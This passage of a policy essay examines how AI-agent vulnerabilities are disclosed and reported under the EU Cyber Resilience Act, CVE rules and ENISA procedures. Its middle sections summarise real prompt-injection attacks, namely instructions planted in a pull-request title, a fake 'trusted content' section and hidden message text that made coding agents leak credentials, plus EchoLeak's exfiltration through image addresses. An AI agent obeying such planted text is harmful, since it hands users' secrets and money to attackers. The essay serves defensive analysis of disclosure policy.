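The first two cases are straightforward because the guidance expressly includes browser extensions, and any servers that meet the three conditions are covered along with them. However, SCHUTZWERK points out that for products placed on the market before 11 December 2027, only the reporting duties apply unless the product later undergoes a substantial modification. Agents change quickly, so many may undergo one, but a vendor that makes only small changes could have only the reporting duties for years.

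Excluding web-based agents is harder to justify. Their users have no fix to install, but they have as much reason as users of installed agents to want a warning about what they may already have lost.

The exclusion can also depend on an unrelated business decision. Suppose the vendor of a web-based agent releases a phone app for it. The app is a product with digital elements, and the servers that carry out its functions would probably become part of that product. A weakness on those servers would then fall under the Act, even though browser users already faced the same danger before the app's release.

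Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive (2022/2555), partly fills this gap. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's introductory text, NIS2 applies to cloud services, including software that a provider runs and customers use remotely. It requires covered organisations to manage their security risks and report certain incidents. But it does not directly set security requirements for products, and for cloud services it generally covers only medium-sized and larger providers. A small start-up could therefore run a web-based agent with access to thousands of people's email and fall outside both laws.

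### Free and open-source agents

A free open-source agent can still have a manufacturer. The Commission's draft gives the example of a free open-source VPN that lets users pay for access to additional servers. Its publisher is supplying it commercially because the program helps sell another service. The same rule would probably cover a free coding agent through which the publisher sells access to a model. The rule also applies if the publisher requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising, or provides security updates only to donors. Ordinary donations and separate, optional consultancy services do not normally make a free program commercial.

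If nobody earns money from the agent in these ways, its publisher may be an "open-source software steward". This is a company, foundation or other legal person that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, by the law firm CMS, explains that stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. Those that provide development infrastructure must also report severe incidents, and those that contribute engineers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities they learn of. But stewards, unlike manufacturers, do not have to repair each vulnerability.

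A company that publishes free and paid editions with almost the same code could therefore be the steward of the free edition and the manufacturer of the paid one. If both contained the same vulnerability, the Act would require the company to repair it only in the paid edition. A private individual who publishes an agent without earning money from it has no duties under the Act.

These exemptions protect volunteers from obligations that might make them stop publishing, but they also leave some users without a responsible company. A business that builds the free agent into its own commercial product takes on the manufacturer's duties for that product. People who install the free agent directly may have to maintain it themselves, including old copies that nobody else updates.

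### Sending one report to several companies

The person who finds a weakness may not know which company's part has failed. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is designed to send one report to every company that may need it.

A survey of 12 existing reporting systems covered AI developers, security agencies and coordinators, and public databases of AI incidents. Eight of the 12 had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, which added to the work of reporting one flaw to several companies. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

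Consultations for the FLARE-AI reporting form between June and August 2025 involved 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. People who submit reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to decide what to do. FLARE-AI has six required fields and many optional ones, and shows only the questions relevant to earlier answers. During its development, security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found.

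The finder identifies the affected system and describes the problem. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients, which may include the developer, a security agency and an incident database. The finder chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends each one the same machine-readable report. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports, which avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired weaknesses for attackers to steal.

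With such a system, the bookkeeper could send the report to Tallyman's vendor, the model developer and the connector maker at the same time, so no company could withhold it from the others. But the bookkeeper would first have to know which model and connector Tallyman contained. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through such supply chains. They also have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

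Even a report that reaches everyone does not determine who must act. The model developer could say that no current model is immune to planted instructions and that the harness should have checked the change of bank details. The harness vendor could say that the connector supplied text no person would have seen. The connector maker could say that its tool extracts all the text in a document, as advertised, and the bookkeeper could say that it used a setting the vendor offered. All four would have a point, and the bakery's agent could stay unfixed while they argued. FLARE-AI is voluntary, so it cannot settle the dispute.

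A sensible default would make the company that markets the agent responsible for its users' safety, whichever component is at fault. Tallyman's vendor cannot retrain the model, but it can require approval for changes to bank details, replace the connector or switch off automatic payments. The other companies should have to respond to the vendor's reports, fix what they control and pass on warnings that the vendor cannot deliver itself. This would add two duties to those in the Cyber Resilience Act, one for model developers that sell only remote access and one for businesses that set up agents for others. It would do little for users of a volunteer's free agent, because there may be no company to hold responsible.

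## Publishing a weakness

A vendor that learns of a weakness in its agent has to decide whether and when to publish it. Publication gives users, scanner makers and rival vendors the information they need to protect themselves, but attackers get it too. Software security has a customary way of handling this conflict, but vendors have so far applied it unevenly to agents.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

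In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a weakness privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the details come out afterwards. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) do not prescribe one procedure, but they list the common elements. Suppose a researcher discovers the line of text that makes Tallyman, the hypothetical invoice agent, skip the owner's approval of a payment. The usual steps would be:

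1. Private report. The researcher writes to the vendor's security address or fills in its bug bounty form, and includes the planted text, the settings and the number of attempts that worked.
2. Triage. The vendor's engineers try to reproduce the attack, decide whether it is a vulnerability and judge how serious it is.
3. Fix. The engineers change the harness and test the change. The vendor often reserves a CVE number at this stage.
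4. Deadline. The researcher names a date, often 90 days after the report, on which the details will come out even if the vendor has not finished. Until then both sides keep quiet.
5. Advisory. The vendor releases the fix with a notice that lists the affected versions and the first repaired one.
6. CVE record. The vendor, or another organisation with the authority to do so, publishes a record under the reserved number.
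7. Scanner alert. Companies that make scanners add the record to their data. A customer's scanner then finds an old copy of Tallyman and alerts the security team.

Weaknesses in agents are particularly hard to triage when an attack works only occasionally, and hard for scanners to flag when there is no version number to match.

### Who assigns CVE numbers

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign CVE numbers and publish records. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products. Others are national response teams, bug bounty companies, researchers and open-source foundations. Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs. A few "CNAs of last resort" handle cases that no other CNA takes on. MITRE, the programme's non-profit secretariat, is a CNA of last resort.

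A vendor that is a CNA gets the first chance to assign a number to a weakness in its own product. It can decline, but under the rules in force since 25 August 2026 it does not have the last word. What happens next depends on whether the weakness is already public:

- If it is public and the vendor refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, another CNA must assign a number within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal.
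- If it is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure.
- If it is still private and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but does not want to assign a number, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

Red Hat, which is also a Root, can direct its own CNA of last resort to assign a CVE number at the end of a dispute, regardless of why the vendor refused. Vendors that are not CNAs have no right of first refusal. MITRE prefers that these vendors request the number themselves, but it accepts a request from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable and the claim appears unique and valid.

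A CNA effectively gives up its right of first refusal to assign a CVE number if finders can request one only by accepting terms that restrict publication. This could matter for bug bounties, since some programmes pay only researchers who agree to keep their findings confidential.

Several of the rules favour publishing weaknesses in agents. A CNA must not refuse to assign a number solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. It should publish a vulnerability that could cause significant harm or that people outside the company need to act on. It should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards assigning one if it cannot reach a clear decision.

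Under another rule, the ability to get around "inherently imperfect" detection or protection should not normally count as a vulnerability, which gives agent vendors a respectable reason to decline to publish. A vendor could say that its defences against prompt injection are imperfect by nature, so an attack that gets past them is not a new vulnerability. This argument is fair when the attack only makes the agent write something silly, but it is weaker when the agent hands over a password, because the vendor also chose to give password access to an agent that reads text from strangers.

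The programme is voluntary, and its main sanction is to revoke a company's status as a CNA. A vendor that lost this status would no longer control the records for its own products, but it would not have to pay anyone or repair anything.

### Three bounties and no public notice

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him develop it. The attack worked against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. Each agent read text that outsiders could write, and ran in an environment that held passwords and access keys.

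Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for security problems. Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed change, and the agent ran his commands and posted the stolen credentials with its findings in a public comment. He attacked Google's Gemini CLI Action by adding a fake section of "trusted content" to a discussion, and the agent published its own access key. He hid the instructions for GitHub's Copilot Agent in a part of a message that the website doesn't display. A person had to assign that message to Copilot, whereas the other two attacks could start without any action by the victim.

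All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

| Product | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one tool and expanded the security advice in the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's standing instructions |
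| Copilot Agent | $500 | Classified the weakness as a known architectural limitation |

Anthropic received the report in October 2025. The company asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access keys, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid the $100. GitHub at first called the Copilot finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March 2026.

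The repairs were narrow. Google added instructions for the model to follow but did not change the agent's tools. Anthropic blocked a command that lists running programs but did not limit the agent to the tools a security review needs. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle with different wording, although he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

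The silence mattered most to users on pinned versions, who included some of the most careful users. Programmers often specify the exact version of an outside tool in their build systems so that an attacker who takes over the tool can't send them a malicious update. GitHub recommends this practice. A project that followed the advice would have kept the old version of the agent, and its scanner would not have warned about it.

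None of the three companies objects to CVE records on principle. The folder error in Claude Code received one in 2025, and Anthropic and Google later published records for weaknesses that Elad Meged presented in August 2026. The vendors had an argument for keeping quiet about Guan's attack before April. None of them had a complete repair, and a detailed advisory would have shown attackers a method that might work on many other agents. But an advisory could have left out the planted text and still told customers how to protect themselves without a repair, by removing passwords from the agent's environment or no longer running it on strangers' messages.

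After Guan published the weakness, attackers had the information even if the vendor stayed silent. A legal duty to issue an advisory would be easiest to justify at that point, because the advisory would add practical help for users.

### A public record for a repaired hosted agent

Microsoft took a different approach to EchoLeak, a weakness in its hosted agent Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could steal confidential information by emailing an employee. The email contained instructions for Copilot that were worded as though they were meant for the employee, which helped them get past Microsoft's filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve the email together with confidential files. The instructions then made Copilot put details from those files into the web address of an image. The browser fetched the image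 automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft published the record, CVE-2025-32711, in June 2025 after repairing Copilot on its own servers. It said the weakness had not affected any customers. A year earlier, Microsoft had announced that it would publish CVE records for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers had no update to install.

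Microsoft's customers received a public record of EchoLeak, though they did not need to do anything, while the users of Guan's three agents received no record, though some of them needed to replace old versions and change passwords. The EchoLeak record still let rival companies check whether their own agents loaded images in the same way, and customers learned from it that their agent had been open to a serious attack. But individual customers could not use the record to find out whether somebody had used the attack against them before the repair, and had only Microsoft's general assurance.

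### Whether publication hastens repairs

Supporters of publication argue that it puts pressure on vendors. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured the effect with records from two organisations that tracked vulnerabilities. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

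The result is less clear in a simple plot of some of the team's data. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, plots how long vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 remained unpatched after public or private disclosure, and presents the plot as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Such a raw comparison can mislead because the publicly and privately disclosed vulnerabilities may differ in severity or vendor. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tried to account for such differences, so their estimate deserves more weight, but it depends on whether they accounted for the right ones.

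Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen reported on 376 vulnerabilities that the team had submitted under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 (93%) and decided not to fix 14, and the other 11 were still unfixed. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, and vendors missed only one deadline in 2021.

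These figures show that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not how much of the improvement the deadline caused. Schoen had no comparable group of vulnerabilities without a deadline, and vendors were getting better at repairs anyway. Most of the vendors were also large companies that would not want Google to embarrass them. A start-up with three engineers might panic or do nothing when given the same deadline.

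Both sets of evidence come mainly from software that had to be built, tested and sent out to users. The vendor of a hosted agent can often change its instructions or permissions within hours, so a 90-day limit could be far too long. Retraining a model to resist a new attack may take longer. Still, publication seems to push agent vendors to act too, since Cline acted on Khan's finding only after he published it.

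Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a weakness, which vendor and product are affected and when the 90 days will end. It keeps the technical details private. If the vendor fixes the weakness in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before releasing those details, so that users can install the fix. A similar rule for agents would put early pressure on the vendor without showing attackers how to exploit the weakness, though they could use the product's name to decide where to start looking.

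### Whether publication draws attacks

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on three groups of vulnerabilities: secret, published without a patch, and published with a patch. On average, the patched vulnerabilities attracted the most attacks. This is plausible because a patch shows attackers which part of the code was faulty, and they know that many people will be slow to install it.

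When a vendor patched a secret vulnerability, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, whereas they fell after it patched one that was already public. For a vendor with an unpublished weakness, the most dangerous period may therefore begin on the day it releases the patch, especially now that attackers can turn a patch into a working attack much faster than in 2006.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared vulnerabilities that were fully disclosed to the public with those disclosed through more limited channels. With full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets.

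*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Immediate disclosure made attacks spread sooner and to slightly more targets, but the total number of attacks fell slightly. The total may have fallen because defenders also acted sooner, so attackers gave up earlier. If that is right, publication does most of its harm in the first days, and a vendor can reduce that harm by having a fix and clear instructions ready when the weakness is published.

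None of these researchers studied AI agents. Attackers may find some agent weaknesses easier to copy, since a prompt injection can be a few sentences of ordinary English. But the vendor of a hosted agent can block an attack for every user before anyone publishes the details, which was rarely possible for the software in these studies.

### When compulsory disclosure could do harm

*Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) presents an economic model of a company that discovers a vulnerability in software it has already sold. The company can disclose the vulnerability and issue an update, or do neither. Installing the update takes time and effort, so customers who would lose little in an attack don't install it. Disclosure protects the customers who update but exposes the others, because attackers can study the update to learn how the vulnerability works. If the company stays silent,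 attackers may still find the vulnerability on their own.

In this model, mandatory disclosure does not always leave society better off. For example, suppose a product has 100 customers. An attack would cost 60 of them €1,000 each and the other 40 €50 each. Installing the update takes €100 worth of each customer's time. After disclosure, attackers are certain to strike every customer who has not updated.

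The 60 customers with more to lose install the update, at a total cost of €6,000. The other 40 would rather risk losing €50 each than spend €100, so they lose €2,000. Disclosure therefore costs the customers €8,000. If the company says nothing, an attack would cost them €62,000, but it happens only if attackers find the vulnerability themselves. The two policies cost the same when the chance of that is 8,000/62,000, or about 13%. If the chance is lower, compulsory disclosure costs the customers more than silence would.

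Now suppose the chance is 30%. Silence costs the customers an expected €18,600, and disclosure would save €10,600 of that. The company might still prefer silence if it charges one price and wants to keep all its customers. The 40 who won't update have an expected loss of €15 each under silence and €50 under disclosure, so disclosure would reduce what they would pay for the product by €35. To keep them, the company would have to lower its price by €35 for all 100 customers, giving up €3,500. A legal duty would help here because the company bears a cost from disclosure while most of the benefit goes to its customers.

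Agents depart from the model in two ways. Automatic updates let users install a fix with almost no effort, which makes disclosure safer. AI tools are also making vulnerabilities easier to find. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io newsletter on the law and policy of vulnerability disclosure, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities by itself during testing. If attackers have similar tools, they are more likely to find a vulnerability that the vendor has kept quiet about, so silence protects fewer people.

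In the model, customers skip an update because they have little to lose, but the bakery that uses Tallyman may skip one because it has never heard of the problem, even though a forged invoice could ruin it. Publication could harm such customers more than the model predicts unless somebody also tells them directly.

The model also leaves out the option of repairing a product without disclosing the vulnerability. Many agent vendors have this option because they host the agent and can repair it in an afternoon.

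### A simple test for publication

The main trade-off can be written as one inequality. Let p be the share of users who install a fix once the weakness is public, d the risk of a successful attack on an unpatched user if the vendor publishes, and s the risk if it does not. Assume that the fix works completely, that nobody installs it without publication, and that an attack harms every user equally. Publishing then reduces expected harm when (1 − p)d < s.

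The average risk after publication is (1 − p)d, because only unpatched users remain exposed. Without publication it is s. Publication therefore lowers the expected harm when

(1 − p)d < s.

If 60% of users would patch and the risk without publication is 10%, then p = 0.6 and s = 0.1. The condition becomes 0.4d < 0.1, so d, the risk to unpatched users after publication, must stay below 0.25. Publication would still be worthwhile if it doubled their risk to 20%, but not if it tripled it to 30%.

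For a hosted agent that the vendor has already repaired, p = 1, so the left side is zero however large d becomes. Publishing the details gives attackers nothing to use against that agent. But the repair protects everyone whether or not the vendor publishes, so the risk without publication is also zero, and publication makes no difference to future attacks on the product. The case for publishing therefore depends on other benefits, such as helping users investigate what happened before the repair and helping rival vendors whose products have the same weakness.

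Installed agents often fall between these two cases, because many users receive a silent fix automatically. If a share q would patch even without publication, the condition becomes (1 − p)d < (1 − q)s. The figures in this table are invented for illustration, with s = 0.1 for any user who remains unpatched before publication:

| Situation | Patched without publication (q) | Patched with publication (p) | Publication lowers harm if |
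|---|---|---|---|
| No fix or workaround yet | 0% | 0% | d is below 0.10 |
| Users must install the fix themselves | 0% | 60% | d is below 0.25 |
| Most users update automatically | 90% | 95% | d is below 0.20 |
| Vendor has repaired a hosted agent | 100% | 100% | No effect on future attacks |

The first row supports keeping a weakness private while the vendor works on a fix, because publication can hardly make an attack less likely when users cannot protect themselves. This argument fails if attackers are already using the weakness widely and users can switch off the dangerous feature, since p should include everyone who takes such a precaution.

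In the third row, publication is worthwhile only because it leads half of the remaining 10% to update. If users with pinned versions never saw the advisory, it would raise d without raising p and make them worse off. Publication and notice to users therefore work best together.

Prompt injection complicates the test further because patched users still face some risk. If that risk is r, the average risk after publication is pr + (1 − p)d. With p = 0.6, s = 0.1 and r = 0.05, d has to stay below 0.175 instead of 0.25. A partial fix therefore weakens the case for publishing a detailed recipe, but a vendor can still publish the affected versions and the precautions users should take.

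The Cyber Resilience Act takes much the same approach. From December 2027, manufacturers of the products it covers must publish information about a vulnerability once they have released a security update for it, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. The Act generally leaves out purely web-based agents, so it will not require publication in many of the cases where publication carries the least risk.

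### False records and an overloaded database

A law that relied on CVE records would also depend on a system that is short of staff and easy to abuse. In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published dozens of advisories about supposed vulnerabilities, many of them in SQLite, a small database program that developers build into many other products. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog checked the SQLite claims against the program's source code, built clean copies of it and ran the attacks exactly as the advisories specified.

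The attacks did not work. One advisory cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another listed a new version as the fix, but the relevant file had not changed in that version. JFrog concluded that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated, probably with a language model, and that the other described a real bug with unverified details. JFrog's evidence that an AI wrote them is fairly weak, since it relied partly on a commercial tool for detecting AI text, but the evidence that the vulnerabilities did not exist is much stronger.

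The false claims had nevertheless spread widely. MITRE had given CVE numbers to many of them, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed some as critical. Red Hat first scored one at 10, the maximum, and lowered it to 7.6 by the next day. On Red Hat Bugzilla, the company's public bug tracker, someone read the code behind two of the records, tried to reproduce the problem, and reported that there was none. On the SQLite User Forum (2026), a poster complained that anyone could get a record without validation, but getting one removed required a lot of it.

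Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, writes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July. Coopersmith explains that CNAs that assign CVE numbers for other organisations' products mostly work on trust, and often lack the money, software or technical details to check a claim themselves.

Letting outsiders obtain a record when a vendor refuses can also produce false records. The same route that could have produced records for Guan's findings also let in the false SQLite vulnerabilities. Requiring proof from every finder would stop many fabrications, but a strict standard would exclude real attacks that work on agents only some of the time. If the law required vendors to publish confirmed weaknesses in their own products, finders would need the outside route less often, and most records would come from companies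 that can check the facts.

The number of real vulnerabilities is also rising quickly. *Policy Pulse* reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 CVE records in 2026, well above its original forecast. AI-assisted searches add to the work of checking reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that only one of five vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model reported was valid. Five reports are too few to estimate a general error rate, but volunteers have to examine each one.

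The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards institute NIST, used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE record. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority only to records that meet certain criteria. One criterion, The Hacker News (2026) reports, is inclusion in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

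Other records still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate work. It moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a similar category. Anyone can email NIST to request that it process a particular record, and it will do so as resources allow. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one.

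A CVE record for an agent product may now exist for months without the product details that some scanners need. A legal duty to publish should therefore require the vendor to supply these details itself, in a form that scanners can read. The CVE rules require every record to identify at least one affected product but only recommend listing the repaired versions. For agents, the record should also include the settings that make an attack possible and, if the weakness was on the vendor's servers, the dates when users were exposed.

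## Reporting to public authorities

Unlike publication, a confidential report to a public authority should not reach attackers, so a vendor can send one before a fix exists.

Suppose criminals exploit the same connector in Tallyman and four other products. Each vendor sees two or three odd payments and blames careless customers. An authority that receives all five reports can identify the shared connector and warn a sixth vendor whose customers have not lost money yet. It also has a dated record of what Tallyman's vendor knew, so it can ask a month later why there is still no fix. But this works only if somebody at the authority reads the five reports and notices the connection.

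### What triggers a report under Article 14

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. An attacker inserting malicious code into a product's update channel is one such incident. Khan found that the release process for Cline, a coding agent, was open to this kind of attack. If an attacker now did this to a coding agent, the vendor would have to report it even if no user had installed the malicious release.

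A dangerous weakness that nobody has exploited does not trigger a report. The Act's introduction also exempts weaknesses that researchers find through good-faith testing. The attacks that Guan and Meged demonstrated on coding agents would therefore not have required a report, even though they worked on real products.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A customer's complaint or a news story can prompt that assessment. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for past attacks, but the reporting duty covers products they no longer support.

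This trigger raises two difficulties for agents. An attack on an installed agent may leave evidence only in a log on the customer's machine, so the vendor may never learn of the attack. The Act also does not explain how to count prompt injections. The vendor of a popular browser agent might have to file several reports a day if every new wording were a separate vulnerability, but only one report ever if all prompt injection were a single known weakness. It would be more sensible to count a vulnerability for each route from outsiders' text to a particular power, such as from an invoice to the payment function. Ruohonen (2026), in *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, observes that the Act is mostly silent on how to determine active exploitation even for ordinary software.

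### One exploited agent on the clock

Suppose Tallyman's vendor is based in Belgium and also sells the agent in France and the Netherlands. On Monday 5 October 2026, a bookkeeper phones to say that a client's copy has paid a forged invoice.

| Time | Event | What the vendor owes the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October, 09:00 | The bookkeeper phones | Nothing yet, but it should investigate |
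| Monday, 15:00 | Engineers find the planted line and a log showing that Tallyman skipped the approval step | The clock starts |
| Tuesday 6 October, 15:00 | 24 hours have passed | Early warning: the product, the fact of exploitation and the countries where the product is on sale |
| Thursday 8 October, 15:00 | 72 hours have passed | Notification: the general nature of the weakness and the attack, what the vendor has done and what users can do |
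| Monday 12 October | The vendor releases a fix | Nothing new that day |
| Monday 26 October | 14 days have passed since the fix | Final report: full description, severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

The last date is debatable. The 14 days run from the day a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, and advice to switch off automatic payments is arguably a mitigating measure. If the vendor gave that advice on Thursday 8 October, the final report could be due on 22 October. If a vendor instead reports a severe incident, it has a month from its second report to file the final one.

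The first report, at 24 hours, can be very short. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues) lists the fields on the official form, and a description of the vulnerability is optional at that stage. A two-sentence sample entry in the glossary published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, names the product and version and mentions a workaround and a forthcoming update.

The vendor must also tell affected users. If the attacker read personal data in the bakery's email, data protection law might require the bakery itself to notify a different authority within 72 hours.

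Werry and colleagues point out that Article 14 does not require the vendor to fix what it reports. The Act's duty to repair vulnerabilities starts in December 2027. Until then, Tallyman's vendor could leave the weakness in place without breaching the Act, as long as it met every reporting deadline and informed its users.

The 14-day rule suits prompt injection poorly because a fix may only make attacks harder. The final report would be due two weeks after the first partial measure, when the agent would still follow some planted instructions. The authority can request an interim progress report, but the Act does not provide for regular updates on a partly fixed weakness.

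### Who receives the report

The vendor files each report once, on ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. It goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), in this case Belgium's. The Belgian team forwards it to the French and Dutch teams. Each team gives its country's market surveillance authority the information that authority needs to enforce the Act.

A vendor without a main establishment in the EU reports to the country where its authorised representative is based. If it has no representative, it reports to the country of its main importer, then that of its main distributor, and finally the country where most of its users are. An American company that sells an agent only by download, and has appointed no representative, would probably report to the country where most of its users are. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a report to the wrong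 team may be invalid, and the vendor would then have to submit it again.

The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began. Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that vendors must type each report into a web form because there is no automated connection. The form also cannot yet take voluntary reports, so an outside researcher must contact a national team directly. According to ENISA, the platform's reminder for the 72-hour report counts 48 hours from when the vendor filed its early warning. If Tallyman's vendor filed at 18:00 on Monday, the platform would mark the next report as overdue at 18:00 on Wednesday, 21 hours before the legal deadline.

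A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, which will help many agent start-ups. Under the Act, reporting does not by itself increase a company's liability. This removes one reason not to report, although the report still gives the regulator evidence about the product.

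### When a national team can hold a report back

The Belgian team may delay forwarding a report if the security risks of sharing it outweigh the benefits and restrictions on its handling would not be enough. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) adds that at least one of four conditions must also hold:

- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other effective measure within 72 hours.
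- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack from it.
- The other teams can protect their countries with only part of the report.
- The team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

It may also withhold a report from a particular team that has suffered a break-in or seems unable to keep secrets, and may stop using the platform if attackers have compromised it.

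The second condition fits agents well, since an attack on Tallyman is a single line of text. Anyone who saw that line in a report could paste it into an invoice. But the vendor could report that "text in an invoice can bypass approval" and leave out the line. The French and Dutch teams would still know enough to warn people.

ENISA normally has access to the full reports as soon as the manufacturer submits them. The manufacturer can limit ENISA to an outline of the 72-hour report only in particularly exceptional circumstances, for example when wider sharing would create an imminent high risk or harm the essential interests of the country concerned.

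### How many reports have arrived

There appears to be no public count of the reports received since 11 September 2026. ENISA gave no figure when it updated its answers on 15 October, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028. It is therefore too early to tell whether vendors are complying or whether anyone has reported an attack on an agent.

Ruohonen counted 1,510 actively exploited vulnerabilities in the EU's vulnerability database, using data that predate the reporting duty. The entries go back to about 2015, an average of roughly 140 a year. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, which suggests that the duty may cover only about one known vulnerability in a hundred, or fewer. The number could grow if vendors start reporting attacks they used to keep private.

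All 1,510 had CVE numbers. These figures would not have included attacks on a weakness without one, such as the weakness in OpenAI's Codex workflow.

The authorities also start with very uneven experience. Spain's cybersecurity institute had assigned more vulnerabilities in the database than all the other European public authorities combined. Apart from Spain, only Poland, Finland and Slovakia had taken part through their national teams, and ENISA had coordinated about 2%. None of the 1,291 vulnerabilities that European authorities had coordinated was on the list of exploited ones. Ruohonen takes this to suggest that the authorities had not actively checked for exploitation.

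### Would laws on AI incidents cover the same attack?

The EU's AI Act and two American state laws also require incident reports, but they are concerned mostly with much greater harm.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometrics, to report any "serious incident". This means a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but less time for deaths and the most disruptive incidents.

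Article 73 itself was due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 seems to have little to apply to until then. When it takes effect, many reports about agents will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will have sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

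A separate part of the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but even specialists are unsure what it covers. Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required OpenAI to report an incident that it reported. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

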